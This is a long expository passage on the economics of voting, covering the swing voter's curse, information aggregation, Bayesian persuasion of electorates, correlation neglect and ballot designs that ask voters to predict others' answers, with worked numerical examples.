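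The same thing can happen even when some voters respond to their signals. Suppose the expected turnout is 10,000 in α and 5,000 in β, and signals are right 60 per cent of the time. In one equilibrium, everyone with a signal for B votes for B, and about 44 per cent of those with a signal for A vote for A. A gets about 26 per cent of the vote in α and 17.5 per cent in β, so B wins in both states. A tie is roughly as likely in either state, because the vote is closer in α but the electorate is smaller in β, which gives chance more effect there.

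This equilibrium would unravel if a few more people voted for A. Ekmekci and Lauermann show that if some voters can have arbitrarily strong evidence, there are also responsive equilibria that can produce the wrong outcome and survive such disturbances. Neither the option to abstain nor a cost of voting necessarily removes such equilibria. In the reform example, voters who face a cost stay at home because their votes almost never affect the outcome, and the rest behave as they would if voting were free for everyone.

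These equilibria depend on voters comparing extremely small probabilities. In the example with 10,000 and 5,000 voters, the chance of a tie is less than one in 10^500 in both states. Ekmekci and Lauermann note that real elections are much harder to predict than this, and report that their results survive when a small random share of partisans is added. Greater uncertainty about the electorate can remove the curse. If the partisan lead is as uncertain as in the example of sincere voting, the chance of a tie falls only in inverse proportion to the number of voters. Halving the turnout then doubles the chance that a given vote is pivotal, but also halves the chance that a given person is among the voters. These effects cancel, so a pivotal voter no longer learns anything about the state from turnout.

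An election organiser may also make turnout depend on the state. In *Manipulated Electorates and Information Aggregation*, Ekmekci and Lauermann (2020) consider an organiser who knows the state, wants A to win in both states and recruits the voters. The recruits have private signals but don't learn how many others there are. In a 2014 draft with the same title, they found that as the cost of recruiting a voter falls towards zero, there are equilibria in which A wins in both states.

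An organiser who wants to recruit as few voters as possible can produce the necessary difference in turnout. Suppose each recruit votes for A with probability 0.7 in α and 0.6 in β. To keep the risk of losing below 1 per cent, the organiser needs about 30 voters in α and about 130 in β. Turnout is then lower in α, where A is the right choice, and this pattern can lead voters to support A in both states. The organiser does this without telling voters anything, whereas a party that supplies information can also influence their signals.

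### When no strategy can succeed

In the example with an 8-point partisan lead, the right alternative would always win if the partisans on both sides voted by coin toss, because the informed independents would then decide every election. But the partisans have no reason to vote this way. Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga (2021), in *Full Information Equivalence in Large Elections*, identify a failure that would remain even if all voters had the same preferences and could agree in advance on how to vote.

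Suppose there are three states and two signals, "left" and "right". The share of voters who receive "right" is 20 per cent in the first state, 50 per cent in the second and 80 per cent in the third. All voters want B in the second state and A in the other two. For example, B might be a candidate whom voters want only if he is a moderate, when each voter has heard only that he leans left or only that he leans right.

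A strategy consists of two numbers: the probability x of voting for A after "right" and the probability y of voting for A after "left". If a share m of voters receive "right", A's expected share of the vote is

mx + (1 − m)y.

This is a straight line in m, so A's share in the middle state is the average of its shares in the outer states. If A gets more than half the vote in both outer states, it also gets more than half in the middle one. Changing the voting rule does not help, because the same reasoning applies to any share A might need to win. If the three states are equally likely, a large electorate can choose correctly in at most two of them, and it can do as well by always choosing A.

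Together, the voters have the information they need, since anyone who counted the signals in a large electorate could see whether the share of "right" signals was near 20, 50 or 80 per cent. Voting does not reveal it because "right" is evidence for A in some circumstances and for B in others, and a voter with one signal cannot tell which applies.

Barelli and colleagues give the general condition, which they call linear refinement. It requires that each signal can be given a score for each alternative so that, in every state, the alternative with the highest average score is one that voters like best. With two alternatives, each signal needs only one weight, and the average weight must be positive wherever A is right and negative wherever B is right.

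To prove this for two alternatives, take such weights and let a voter whose signal has weight b vote for A with probability ½ + γb, where γ is small enough to keep all the probabilities between 0 and 1. A's expected share is then ½ plus γ times the average weight, so the right alternative wins. Conversely, if some strategy always succeeds under majority rule, subtracting ½ from its probabilities of voting for A gives suitable weights. When voters have the same preferences, McLennan's theorem implies that some equilibrium succeeds wherever any strategy does, though other equilibria may fail. With diverse preferences, the condition is still necessary but no longer guarantees a successful equilibrium.

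A third signal can solve the problem in the example. Suppose voters may also hear "moderate". In one outer state, 60 per cent of voters hear "left", 20 per cent hear "moderate" and 20 per cent hear "right". The corresponding shares are 20, 20 and 60 per cent in the other outer state, and 30, 40 and 30 per cent in the middle one. If those who hear "moderate" vote for B, and 70 per cent of the others vote for A, then A gets 56 per cent in the outer states and 42 per cent in the middle one. Barelli and colleagues show that with at least as many signals as states, information structures that make success impossible are extremely rare. When states outnumber signals by enough, such structures are no longer rare.

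Models with two states and two alternatives always meet the condition if the signals are informative at all. Barelli and colleagues therefore warn against the common practice of grouping all the circumstances in which A is right into one state, because it assumes away the difficulty. In the three-state example, grouping the outer states would average their 20 and 80 per cent into 50 per cent, the same as in the middle state. The signals would look worthless, although counting them would reveal the right choice.

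Misleading evidence can create the same problem even when there are only two facts to distinguish. Suppose that signals are right 70 per cent of the time normally but only 40 per cent when a false report is circulating. The share of signals for A is then 70 per cent in α and 30 per cent in β normally, and 40 per cent in α and 60 per cent in β with the false report. From the lowest share to the highest, the right choices are B, A, B and A. No straight line can separate the A cases from the B cases, so no strategy is right in all four. Barelli and colleagues point out that a 2012 result by Michael Mandler, on voters who are unsure how reliable their signals are, is an example.

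How much this matters depends on how often false reports circulate. The impossibility applies only to a single round of simultaneous voting. Barelli and colleagues note that voting in several rounds can overcome some of the limits, since later votes can respond to earlier totals. In the example with the false report, voters could infer from a first-round total near 40 per cent for A that the report was false and that they should elect A.

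## How an interested party can turn an election by supplying information

An interested party can do even more to an election by supplying information than by choosing how many people vote. Heese and Lauermann (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025) study an electorate of partisans and aligned independents with private signals. If nobody interferes, a large election in this setting chooses the alternative that a majority would prefer if it knew the state. Heese and Lauermann prove that someone who sends the voters extra information can bring about any outcome he likes in some equilibrium, including the wrong alternative in both states. This holds even though the voters know the rule by which he chooses his messages and reason correctly.

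Economists call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion. A sender announces how his messages will depend on the state, and the people who receive them update their beliefs correctly. His power over a single decision-maker is limited, because her beliefs must average out to her prior. If she starts by giving α a 30 per cent chance and chooses A only above 50 per cent, no messaging rule can make her choose A more than 60 per cent of the time. A voter, however, acts on what she would believe if her vote were pivotal. Ties are rare, so her beliefs in that event hardly affect the average, and they can be almost anything.

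### Why a broadcast fails

In the earlier example, 30 per cent of voters are partisans of A, 10 per cent are partisans of B and 60 per cent are aligned independents. If a public broadcast raised the probability everyone assigns to α from 50 to 90 per cent, sincere voters would give A about 84 per cent of the vote in both states.

Strategic voters in a very large electorate would vote almost exactly as they did before the broadcast. The equal-margins condition does not involve the prior, so it gives the same induced belief either way. A tiny shift in vote shares makes a tie nine times likelier in β, which cancels the broadcast's effect. If the broadcast reveals the state outright, the informed majority choice wins because voters know the state. Private messages that are independent across voters, given the state, do not help the sender either, because they work like better signals and only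 widen the right alternative's lead.

The result about broadcasts holds only for large electorates. With 1,001 voters, the same broadcast would raise A's expected vote share in β to about 52 per cent, and A would win there nearly nine times in ten. With 10,001 voters, B would win in β more than nine times in ten.

To change the outcome of a large election, then, the sender must write to voters privately and correlate what he tells them.

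### Messages that voters read in reverse

Heese and Lauermann describe a scheme for electing the wrong alternative in both states. The sender usually sends every voter a true message, which favors A in state α and B in state β. With 2n + 1 voters, there is a 1/n chance that he does something else. In that case, each voter has a 1/n² chance of getting a false message and otherwise gets an empty one, which is no evidence about the state. The table shows an equilibrium for the example electorate with 1,001 voters.

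| State and case | Probability | What voters receive | A's expected share | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α, usual | 49.9% | All get a message for A | 30% | B (wrong) |
| β, usual | 49.9% | All get a message for B | 90% | A (wrong) |
| α, rare | 0.1% | Nearly all empty, a few for B | 51.8% | A |
| β, rare | 0.1% | Nearly all empty, a few for A | 49.7% | B |

A voter with a message for A is either in the usual case in α or in the rare case in β. Taken alone, the message favours α by about 125 million to one. But if the others vote as in the table, a tie is more than 10³⁷ times as likely in the rare case in β, where A's expected vote share is 49.7 per cent, as in the usual case in α, where it is 30 per cent. If her vote is pivotal, the state is therefore almost certainly β, so she votes for B unless she is a partisan of A. By the same reasoning, a voter with a message for B votes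 for A unless she is a partisan of B. These are the votes assumed in the table, so the behaviour is an equilibrium, and the wrong alternative wins 99.8 per cent of the time.

The equilibrium requires A's expected vote shares to have this order, from lowest to highest: α in the usual case, β in the rare case, one half, α in the rare case, β in the usual case. The two rare cases are then closest to a tie. Voters with empty messages are in nearly the same position as if there were no sender, so the equal-margins condition puts A's share of their votes close to one half and on the correct side of it, above in α and below in β. Voters with the other messages are almost sure of a state, so A's share of their votes is as lopsided as in a fully informed electorate, but it is low in α and high in β, the reverse of the correct result.

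Voters with empty messages offset the effects of the partisans, the prior and the voting rule, so the sender does not need to know any of them. The scheme works under any supermajority rule whose threshold an informed electorate would reach in state α but not in state β. It also works when the state varies continuously, where the vote without a sender is even closer.

He also needs little power to commit himself to his rule. Suppose the rule binds him only with some probability, and otherwise he sends whatever message suits him. Given how the voters behave, he then prefers to send a message for A in α and a message for B in β, which the rule requires nearly all the time anyway. With 1,001 voters, it is enough for the rule to bind him slightly more than 0.2 per cent of the time. He doesn't need to know the state for certain either. If voters' signals are binary and equally accurate in both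 states, evidence as good as two voters' signals combined is enough for him to make the outcome depend on his own evidence in any way he likes.

Heese and Lauermann point out that voters can be uncertain about the quality of other people's information even without a sender, for instance when they don't know how many others have believed a dubious post on social media. An observer who cannot rule out such extra information must treat every outcome as possible in equilibrium, so the guarantee of the 1997 theorem covers every equilibrium only if the voters' evidence is known to be independent.

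### How many voters, and how many strategic ones

With 101 voters in the same example, the scheme fails because a pivotal voter would believe the message. A message for A still favors α by more than 120,000 to one, but a tie is now at most about 6,100 times as likely in the rare case in β as in α.

Smaller groups are easier to manipulate if there are no partisans and the sender only wants A to win in both states. Heese and Lauermann give an example with 11 voters, thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, a prior of one third for α and signals that are right two thirds of the time. In the usual case, all voters again learn the state. In the rare case, which has probability 1/15, everyone gets an empty message if the state is β, and a few voters get a false message for B if it is α. A voter with a message for A therefore knows that the state is α. A voter with a message for B infers that, if her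 vote is pivotal, she is probably in the rare case and the state is α. About 99 per cent of voters whose message isn't empty vote for A, and A wins at least 93 per cent of the time. If everybody knew the state, A would win a third of the time.

Their other example has 199 voters, 40 per cent of them sincere, with a prior of 0.4 for α and signals that are right 60 per cent of the time. The sender usually sends everyone the same message whatever the state, but in rare cases sends it to only a few voters, and only in α. The message by itself tells a voter almost nothing about the state, so the sincere voters split, with most of them against A. A strategic voter reasons that if her vote is pivotal, this is probably the rare case, so the state is probably α. Nearly all strategic voters therefore vote for A, which gets more than 75 per cent of the vote in the usual case and wins about 99 per cent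 of the time.

In both examples A wins in both states, which requires less of voters than electing the wrong alternative in each. Suppose a scheme aims to elect the wrong alternative in each state in the electorate with partisans, and a share s of the independents take a message for A at face value. In the usual case in α, A then gets 30 + 60s per cent of the vote. This is a majority if s exceeds a third, and the scheme would then fail in that state.

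It would take little to make voters believe the sender's messages, because with 1,001 voters he sends a false one in only about one election in 125,000. A voter with a message for A is pivotal about once in five billion times, so she has almost no incentive to vote against what she thinks is true. The sender could send false messages in one election in twenty, to one voter in twenty, and still succeed 95 per cent of the time, but the chance that such a vote mattered would remain below one in ten thousand. The theorem is best read as a warning about the strategic model's predictions, and only weakly as a forecast of what a propagandist could do.

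### Where the scheme can fail

Even fully strategic voters need not play the equilibrium the sender wants. Heese and Lauermann prove that the same scheme always has another equilibrium, in which the informed majority choice wins. In the example with 1,001 voters, A gets about 60 per cent of the vote in the usual case in α, and about 41 per cent in β. In the limit the shares approach 51.1 and 48.9 per cent, the same as in an election without a sender. This happens even though everybody has been told the truth, because voters who receive a message for A must remain unsure whether to believe it.

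They give two reasons to take the bad equilibrium seriously. In the good one, a voter's response to her message depends delicately on the whole distribution of preferences, while in the bad one she only has to treat the message as if it came from the rare case. The bad one also survives small mistakes by others, and would be a natural place to start. If a voter expects everyone else to vote sincerely, A's vote shares in the example are 90 per cent in the usual case in α and 58.8 per cent in the rare case in β. A tie is still evidence of the rare case, so her best response is to reverse her message.

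When voters have opposed interests, the result also requires that, in every equilibrium of the election without the sender, the vote is closer than it would be if he revealed the state. This always holds if aligned voters outnumber misaligned ones at every threshold. It fails in the earlier example of 60 per cent aligned and 40 per cent misaligned voters, where an informed electorate would decide by a margin of 10 points from one half, while two of the equilibria without a sender have margins of 20. Whether some other scheme would work in such electorates is an open question, but they can choose the wrong outcome even without a sender.

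Voting costs also undermine the scheme. Someone with a definite message thinks she is almost certainly in the usual case, where her vote will not matter, so she tends to stay home. People with empty messages know the race is close and turn out. Low turnout in the usual case makes ties there more likely, so a tie becomes weaker evidence for the rare case.

Heese and Lauermann (2024), in *Persuasion in Elections when Voting is Costly*, find that the sender can still get the wrong alternative elected in both states with probability close to one if voters' own signals are weak enough, or if very few voters are partisans or nearly so. When there are few partisans, voters with empty messages abstain because of the swing voter's curse and leave the decision to the few with definite messages, who vote against what they were told. Turnout is then much lower in the rare case, which makes a tie likelier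 there. Heese and Lauermann suspect, but have not proved, that there may be a real limit on what a sender can do when there are many partisans and signals are precise.

### Senders who know the voters

Earlier models assumed that the sender knew more and the voters less. In *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016), a politician who knows everyone's preferences designs a public test of a proposal, such as a pilot scheme. The voters have no evidence of their own with which to correct what the test suggests.

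In their first example, three voters decide by majority, and there are three equally likely states. In each state, the proposal gives a different voter 1.1 and takes 1 from each of the other two. With no test, each voter expects to lose 0.3, so all vote against. If a test reveals the state, the two losers vote against. The politician instead designs a test that rules out one of the two false states. The voter who would have gained in that state now knows she will lose, but each of the other two has an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, and votes in favour. The proposal always passes, and all three voters are worse off on average than with no test.

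The same can happen to a majority even when all voters would agree if they knew the state, because different test results can win over different majorities. Under simple majority rule, the politician's test never leaves a majority strictly better off. If it did, he could make the test a little less informative, keep that majority's support and win more often.

A stricter voting rule forces the interested party to provide better evidence. If voters agree on which states are better for the proposal, and a majority would reject it without new evidence, then a majority weakly prefers any supermajority rule to simple majority. If voters would also agree on the decision once they knew the state, they all weakly prefer unanimity. *Convicting the Innocent* reached the opposite conclusion about unanimity, because its jurors already hold the evidence and unanimity discourages them from voting according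 to it.

With private messages, a sender who knows the voters can do more. Suppose eleven voters decide by majority. They all want A in state α and B in state β, and the sender wants the opposite. Usually he advises everyone to vote for the wrong alternative. Rarely, he advises six voters, picked at random, to vote for the right one and the other five to vote for the wrong one. A voter advised to vote for A can change the result only in the rare case in α, when she is one of exactly six, so she should follow the advice. Heese and Lauermann adapt this construction from *Pivotal persuasion* by Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019). It requires the sender to know how many partisans there are and to produce majorities of exactly one vote. When voters' preferences and signals are private, he cannot do this and has to rely on voters adjusting their own behavior to keep the vote close in the rare case.

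*Pivotal Persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) mainly studies actions that voters suffer personally for supporting, such as a public stand against an employer. The sender's best strategy is to make those who would suffer least more likely than other voters to support the action when it is wrong. An early version, *Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015), describes the messages as creating several possible winning coalitions that a voter cannot tell apart. The 2018 paper finds that the sender cannot be certain of success if no voter would choose the action on her own without being persuaded.

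### Voters who take their sources at face value

Independent messages can mislead sincere voters, who do not offset them as strategic voters do. *Social Media and Democracy* (Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman, 2022) studies a platform that wants A to win and sends each user a separate message. Users vote sincerely, and their own evidence is right 55 per cent of the time. If A is better, the platform tells every user so. If B is better, it tells 30 per cent of users the truth and the other 70 per cent that A is better. A user whose own evidence favours B, but who is told that A is better, puts the probability that A is better at 54 per cent. Everyone who is told that A is better therefore votes for A, and A wins even when B is better.

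This scheme works only if users' own evidence is right less than two thirds of the time. With a subtler scheme, in which users vote for B only if their evidence and the message both favour it, the platform can succeed until that figure reaches about 71 per cent. Users whose evidence conflicts with the message will all vote for A only if the message is right in state β at least as often as their own evidence. If their evidence is right with probability q, B's share of the vote in β is then at least q², which exceeds one half once q is above about 0.71.

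Those users weigh each piece of evidence correctly. Many people instead treat two reports as independent when both come from the same source, an error known as correlation neglect. *Correlation Neglect, Voting Behaviour and Information Aggregation* (Levy and Razin, 2015) shows that this error can improve the result of an election. In the model, all voters are aligned, with different thresholds, and vote sincerely. Each voter receives two signals, but sometimes the second just repeats the first. A voter who overlooks this becomes too confident in what the signals suggest.

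Suppose that signals are right 60 per cent of the time, the two signals are always the same and thresholds are spread evenly. A voter who understands this gives α a probability of 0.6 or 0.4, so only voters with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 are responsive. A voter who counts the signal twice gives α a probability of 0.69 or 0.31. Voters with thresholds between 0.31 and 0.69 now follow their signals, and the right alternative's share rises from 52 to about 54 per cent. Each of the extra responsive voters makes a worse decision judged by her own preferences, but the vote count reflects more information.

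The gain can decide an election. In an example, 22 per cent of voters are partisans of A, 18 per cent are partisans of B and the other 60 per cent are independents as above. If voters understand the correlation, A wins in β with 50.8 per cent of the vote, even though B is better. If they neglect it, A gets 49.7 per cent in β and loses, but still wins in α.

The effect depends on which way the voters whose behaviour changes were leaning. Let λ be the share of them who would otherwise have voted for B whatever their signal, and let q be the accuracy of a signal. In α, those who leaned towards B now vote for A with probability q, so A gains qλ. Those who leaned towards A now vote for B with probability 1 − q, so A loses (1 − q)(1 − λ). On balance, the right alternative gains in α if λ exceeds 1 − q and, by the same reasoning, in β if λ is below q. If signals are right 60 per cent of the time,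 neglect therefore helps in both states when λ is between 40 and 60 per cent.

Outside that range it lowers the right alternative's share in one state. Levy and Razin show that this does no harm if the whole electorate is a symmetric one shifted in one direction, because the right alternative then loses votes in the state where it wins easily. It can do harm in other electorates. Suppose 20 per cent always vote for A, 40 per cent always vote for B, 20 per cent have a threshold of 0.5 and 20 per cent have a threshold of 0.35. If voters understand the correlation, A gets 52 per cent in α and 48 per cent in β, so the right alternative wins in both states. If they neglect it, those with a threshold of 0.35 start to follow their signals, A's share in α drops to 44 per cent, and B wins there even though A is the right alternative.

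Levy and Razin (2014), in *Online Appendix for “Correlation Neglect, Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation”*, find similar gains from correlation neglect among strategic voters. In a three-voter example where 40 per cent of preferences are at the extreme in favour of one side and signals are right 70 per cent of the time, correlation neglect raises the chance of the right decision from 60 to 68 per cent. Confirmation bias, in which people misread a second signal as agreeing with the first, does not change the vote shares of a symmetric electorate.

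Correlation neglect helps only if different voters' errors remain independent. If everyone hears the same misleading report twice, neglect only moves more votes the wrong way. Glaeser and Sunstein (2009) showed that it also does harm when people pool their information before deciding, because the whole group then acts like one overconfident person.

Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2021), in *Polarized Extremes and the Confused Centre*, found that campaigners can manipulate voters who understand how reliable each campaign is but not how the campaigns are related. A campaigner does best to spread good news out, so that one campaign tends to deliver it when another does not, and sometimes to deliver all the bad news together. When campaigns compete for targeted groups, voters at the extremes grow further apart, while moderates' decisions become more variable but better on average.

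## Voters who coordinate, and ballots that ask for more than a vote

In Heese and Lauermann's worst case, no voter can gain by changing her own vote, although the wrong alternative wins in both states. But if all the independents agreed to take the sender's messages at face value, A would nearly always get about 90 per cent of the vote in α and 30 per cent in β, and every independent would be better off. A Nash equilibrium rules out only gains from one voter changing her strategy alone, whereas parties, unions and campaign groups try to change many votes at once.

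Nash equilibrium tests a plan only against deviations by one voter at a time, so it can also rule out good plans. In the earlier example, with 30 per cent partisans of A, 10 per cent partisans of B and signals that are right 60 per cent of the time, the equilibrium with 1,001 voters elects the right alternative 88 per cent of the time in α and 58 per cent in β. Suppose the independents instead agree to vote for B after a signal for B, and for A two thirds of the time after a signal for A. A then gets 54 per cent of the vote in α and 46 per cent in β, and the right alternative wins about 99 per cent of the time in each state. Every independent gains, whatever her threshold of doubt. The plan is not a Nash equilibrium, because an independent with a threshold of 0.9 would do better to vote for B every time. But her vote is pivotal only about once in a thousand elections, so she loses almost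 nothing by keeping to the plan.

### Equilibria that no group can upset

A strong Bayes Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no group of voters, of any size, can change its members' strategies so that at least one member gains and none loses. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1959 for games with complete information. In the voting version, group members agree on a plan before receiving their signals and compare the payoffs they expect at that stage. Work on large elections uses an approximate version that ignores gains smaller than some ε, including the tiny gains that drive pivotal reasoning, and lets ε shrink to zero as the electorate grows.

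Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*, give an example with a partisan of A, a partisan of B and an independent. If the partisans vote for their own sides and the independent follows her signal, no voter can gain by changing her vote alone. Suppose the two states are equally likely and signals are right 60 per cent of the time. If all three agree to follow their signals, the chance of the right outcome rises from 60 to 64.8 per cent. A still wins half the time, so neither partisan loses. The agreement would not last, because either partisan would then gain by returning to voting for her own side. Strong equilibrium is hard to achieve because its definition does not require a group's new plan to be stable.

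In large elections without misaligned voters, however, such equilibria always exist. Han and colleagues assume that neither side's partisans are a majority, that everyone knows the share of each type of voter, and that everybody, including partisans, values A more in α than in β. They prove that a strategy leads to the informed majority choice with probability approaching one if and only if it is a strong equilibrium with ε approaching zero.

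Suppose the right alternative keeps losing some of the time. Neither side's partisans can win alone, so the independents can always vote in a way that puts A's vote share above one half in α and below one half in β. They all gain by switching, so the original strategy was not a strong equilibrium.

If the right alternative almost always wins, the independents have almost nothing left to gain. Any change must make A win less often in α or more often in β. Because A matters more to its partisans in α, they would accept a loss there only in return for more than one extra win in β. B's partisans would want more than one extra win in α for each loss in β, so the two sides cannot make a deal. Neither side can gain by acting alone, provided its members already vote for their own alternative.

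An electorate does not always choose correctly when independents simply follow their signals. In one of the paper's examples, A needs 60 per cent of the vote, and 20 per cent of voters are partisans of A, 30 per cent are partisans of B and 50 per cent are independents. A signal for A has probability 0.8 in α and 0.6 in β. If the independents follow their signals, A's expected share in α is exactly 60 per cent, so A loses there about half the time. If one in three independents with a signal for B votes for A anyway, A gets 63.3 per cent in α and 56.7 per cent in β, and a large electorate chooses correctly.

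The theorem makes strategic behaviour look much more benign than the single-voter theory does. But it assumes that the independents can find one another and agree on how often to vote against their signals, and in most elections they are the least organised voters.

### When the other side can organise too

Deng and colleagues studied the case with no partisans and two groups with opposite preferences. A community votes on a housing tax that may raise rents (state α) or lower them (state β). Landlords want the tax, A, only if it raises rents, and tenants want it only if it lowers them. Landlords are the majority, so they are the aligned group. A signal for A has probability 0.75 in α and 0.5 in β.

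Suppose landlords vote for A with probability x after a signal for A and probability y after a signal for B. The share of their votes that goes to the right alternative is

- 0.75x + 0.25y in α,
- 1 − 0.5x − 0.5y in β.

Weighting the α share by 0.4 and the β share by 0.6 gives an average of 0.6 − 0.2y, so at least one of the shares is no higher than 60 per cent. Landlords reach 60 per cent in both states by always voting for B after a signal for B (y = 0) and voting for A 80 per cent of the time after a signal for A (x = 0.8).

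If landlords make up a share m of the electorate, this strategy gives the right alternative 0.6m of all votes, even if every tenant votes against it. That is a majority if m exceeds 0.5/0.6, or 83.3 per cent. Above this threshold, strong equilibria exist and all of them produce the informed majority choice. More generally, if a signal for A has probability p in α and r in β, and p + r is at least one, the threshold is (p + r)/(2p).

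At or below the threshold there is no strong equilibrium. If landlords are 80 per cent of voters, their best strategy gives A only 48 per cent of all votes in α, so the tenants can defeat the tax there by all voting against it. If the landlords expect this, they can follow their signals exactly, which gives A 60 per cent in α and 40 per cent in β. The tenants can then switch to voting for the tax, which raises A's share in β to 60 per cent. Each group can always answer the other's strategy.

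The wrong alternative may still lose, since the outcome depends on which group guesses the other's plan. But the result is much less favourable to majority rule than Bhattacharya's, which requires only that aligned voters outnumber misaligned ones at every threshold. That condition is enough only when misaligned voters act individually, each on her own evidence. If they can vote as a bloc, no arrangement is stable unless the majority is large or its evidence is good.

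Opposed groups can also have reasons to cooperate before the signals arrive. Deng and colleagues give an example with equally likely states, the same signals, two aligned voters and one misaligned voter. The aligned voters value B in β at 5 and A in α at 1. The misaligned voter values B in α at 5 and A in β at 1. If all three vote for A after a signal for A and for B otherwise, A wins 84 per cent of the time in α and half the time in β. If each instead votes for A with probability one third whatever her signal, A wins only 26 per cent of the time in either state. All three are better off voting this second way, because each cares most about a state in which she wants B. Above the threshold, such deals disappear because the aligned voters already get almost everything they want.

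### Asking voters what others will say

Under majority rule, the landlords' best strategy discards evidence, because one in five of those with a signal for A must vote for B to keep the totals on the correct sides of 50 per cent. Officials could instead ask voters for their evidence and choose a better dividing line. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, designed a ballot of this kind for electorates of partisans and independents. Their example is a university department deciding whether to hire someone. After separate interviews with the candidate, each member picks one of four statements:

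- I definitely want to hire the candidate.
- I definitely want to reject the candidate.
- I am more inclined to hire the candidate than I was before the interview.
- I am more inclined to reject the candidate than I was before the interview.

Anyone who picks one of the last two options also predicts what percentage of the department will pick "definitely hire" or "more inclined to hire". The wording refers to a change of opinion because a member whose estimate rose from 10 to 30 per cent has received good news about the candidate, even if she would still vote against hiring.

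If more than half of the members definitely want the same outcome, the department chooses it. Otherwise, the department hires the candidate if the actual percentage for the two favourable statements exceeds the median prediction. To calculate that median, officials record a prediction of 0 for each member who definitely wants to hire and 100 for each who definitely wants to reject.

Suppose 20 per cent of members definitely want to hire, 10 per cent definitely want to reject and 70 per cent are independents. The candidate is equally likely to be good (α) or bad (β), and an independent forms a favourable impression with probability 0.75 in α and 0.5 in β. Favourable statements then make up 72.5 per cent of the total in α and 55 per cent in β, so a simple majority rule would hire even a bad candidate. An independent with a favourable impression thinks α is 60 per cent likely and predicts that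 65.5 per cent of statements will be favourable. One with an unfavourable impression thinks α is 33 per cent likely and predicts 60.8 per cent. Each prediction is an average of the two possible results, weighted by how likely the member thinks each state is, so it lies between them. The candidate is therefore good if the actual percentage is above the predictions and bad if it is below them. Drazen Prelec and colleagues had already used this idea in their "surprisingly popular" method for finding the correct answer to a question.

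Honest answers are a strong equilibrium in a large electorate. When everyone answers honestly, independents get the right outcome almost every time. A voter who definitely wants to hire can help her side only by raising the favourable percentage and lowering the median prediction, and an honest answer already does both as much as she can. Partisans of opposite sides can't make a deal, for the same reason as under majority rule.

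The chance of error falls exponentially with the number of voters. In the example, 101 voters who answered as the theory assumes would choose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time in each state. The design also works for a two-thirds rule if officials use the prediction two thirds of the way up the ranking instead of the median. In a simpler version, everyone makes a prediction and officials record it unchanged. Partisans then have a reason to exaggerate, but their gain from exaggerating is negligible in a large electorate.

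Voters might find the result hard to accept without a good deal of explanation. In state β of the example, 55 per cent of ballots favour hiring, but the candidate is rejected because members expected an even higher share.

The ballot also requires everyone to know how many voters of each type there are. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that without this knowledge, no method that ignores voters' identities can guarantee the informed majority choice in an equilibrium of this kind where voters of the same type behave alike. In their proof, either everyone is an independent, or a third of voters are partisans of A. One independent in six receives a signal for A in α, and none does in β. The partisans can pose as independents and toss a coin to decide which signal to claim. About one sixth of ballots in β then report a signal for A, the same proportion as in α without partisans. A method that reliably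 picks A in α without partisans will also pick A in β with them at least 86 per cent of the time.

### The smallest majority that any ballot can protect

When the landlords and the tenants want opposite things, both groups have reasons to lie about their evidence or predictions. Deng and colleagues adapted the ballot for this case. Each voter reports which alternative she would want in state β, which signal she received, what share of the other voters she thinks received the same signal, and how likely she thinks each state is. She then answers the questions about the other voters and the state again, as if she had received the opposite signal.

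Officials can work out from her answers how reliable the signals are. In the housing example, a voter with a signal for A expects 65 per cent of others to have one and gives α a probability of 60 per cent. With a signal for B, she would expect 58.3 per cent of others to have a signal for A and give α a probability of 33.3 per cent. Her expectation rises by 6.7 points when her belief in α rises by 26.7, so signals for A must be 25 points more common in α than in β. Her answers then imply that 75 per cent of voters get a signal for A in α and 50 per cent do in β. Each voter's answers imply a dividing line, here 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5), or 60 per cent, and officials use the median of these lines. They infer α if more than 60 per cent report a signal for A, and choose what the larger group wants in the state they infer.

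The tenants can shift the reported percentage, but not the median line or which group is larger. In α, their best lie is to claim signals for B, so a share 0.75m of ballots report a signal for A. In β, they would all claim signals for A, which raises that share to 0.5m + (1 − m). The line separates the two shares if m exceeds 80 per cent, compared with 83.3 per cent under majority rule. In general, the threshold is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the difference between the two signal rates. The ballot designed by Schoenebeck and Tao can fail at a majority of 84 per cent, because its line lies somewhere between 58.3 and 65 per cent and the tenants can push the share in α down to 63 per cent.

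If signals are equally accurate in both states, majority rule has the threshold 1/(1 + Δ), and Deng and colleagues prove that no ballot can do better. Their result covers methods that ignore voters' identities, and equilibria in which either voters answer honestly or voters of the same type behave alike. In the proof, the misaligned voters imitate the aligned ones.

For example, suppose signals are right 70 per cent of the time and 60 per cent of voters are aligned, which is below the threshold of 71.4 per cent. Aligned voters who report a signal for A make up 42 per cent of all ballots in α and 18 per cent in β. The misaligned voters, who do not know the state, can all pose as aligned voters and claim a signal for A either 20 or 80 per cent of the time. Half of all ballots report a signal for A if they choose 20 per cent in α, or if they choose 80 per cent in β. Officials cannot tell these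 two cases apart, so they must choose A equally often in both. If they usually choose A, the misaligned voters can usually win in β by claiming a signal for A 80 per cent of the time. If they usually choose B, the misaligned voters can usually win in α by claiming one 20 per cent of the time. Under honest voting the misaligned voters lose in both states, so they gain by lying.

The theorem does not formally cover the housing example, where signals are more reliable in one state than in the other. But the same imitation still equalises the average number of reports in that example whenever the majority is 80 per cent or less. The spread of the totals differs slightly between the two cases, but not by enough for officials to tell the cases apart reliably.

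### Groups of limited size

Few groups can coordinate every member. In *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, Han, Tao and colleagues (2025) define an equilibrium in which no group of up to k people can gain by changing their strategies together. With k = 1 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and with k equal to the whole electorate it is a strong equilibrium. They developed it mainly for schemes that pay people when their reports agree with others', but suggested applying it to voting.

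In *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations*, Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025) studied two opposed groups under majority rule. They calculated how large a group of coordinating voters an equilibrium can withstand while still leading a large electorate to the informed majority choice. Their formulas give these limits for the housing example.

| Landlords' share of the electorate | Share of the electorate that must coordinate to upset the most robust equilibrium |
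|---|---|
| Above 83.3% | No group can |
| 66.7% to 83.3% | 16.7% |
| 60% | 10% |
| Just above 50% | 6.25% |

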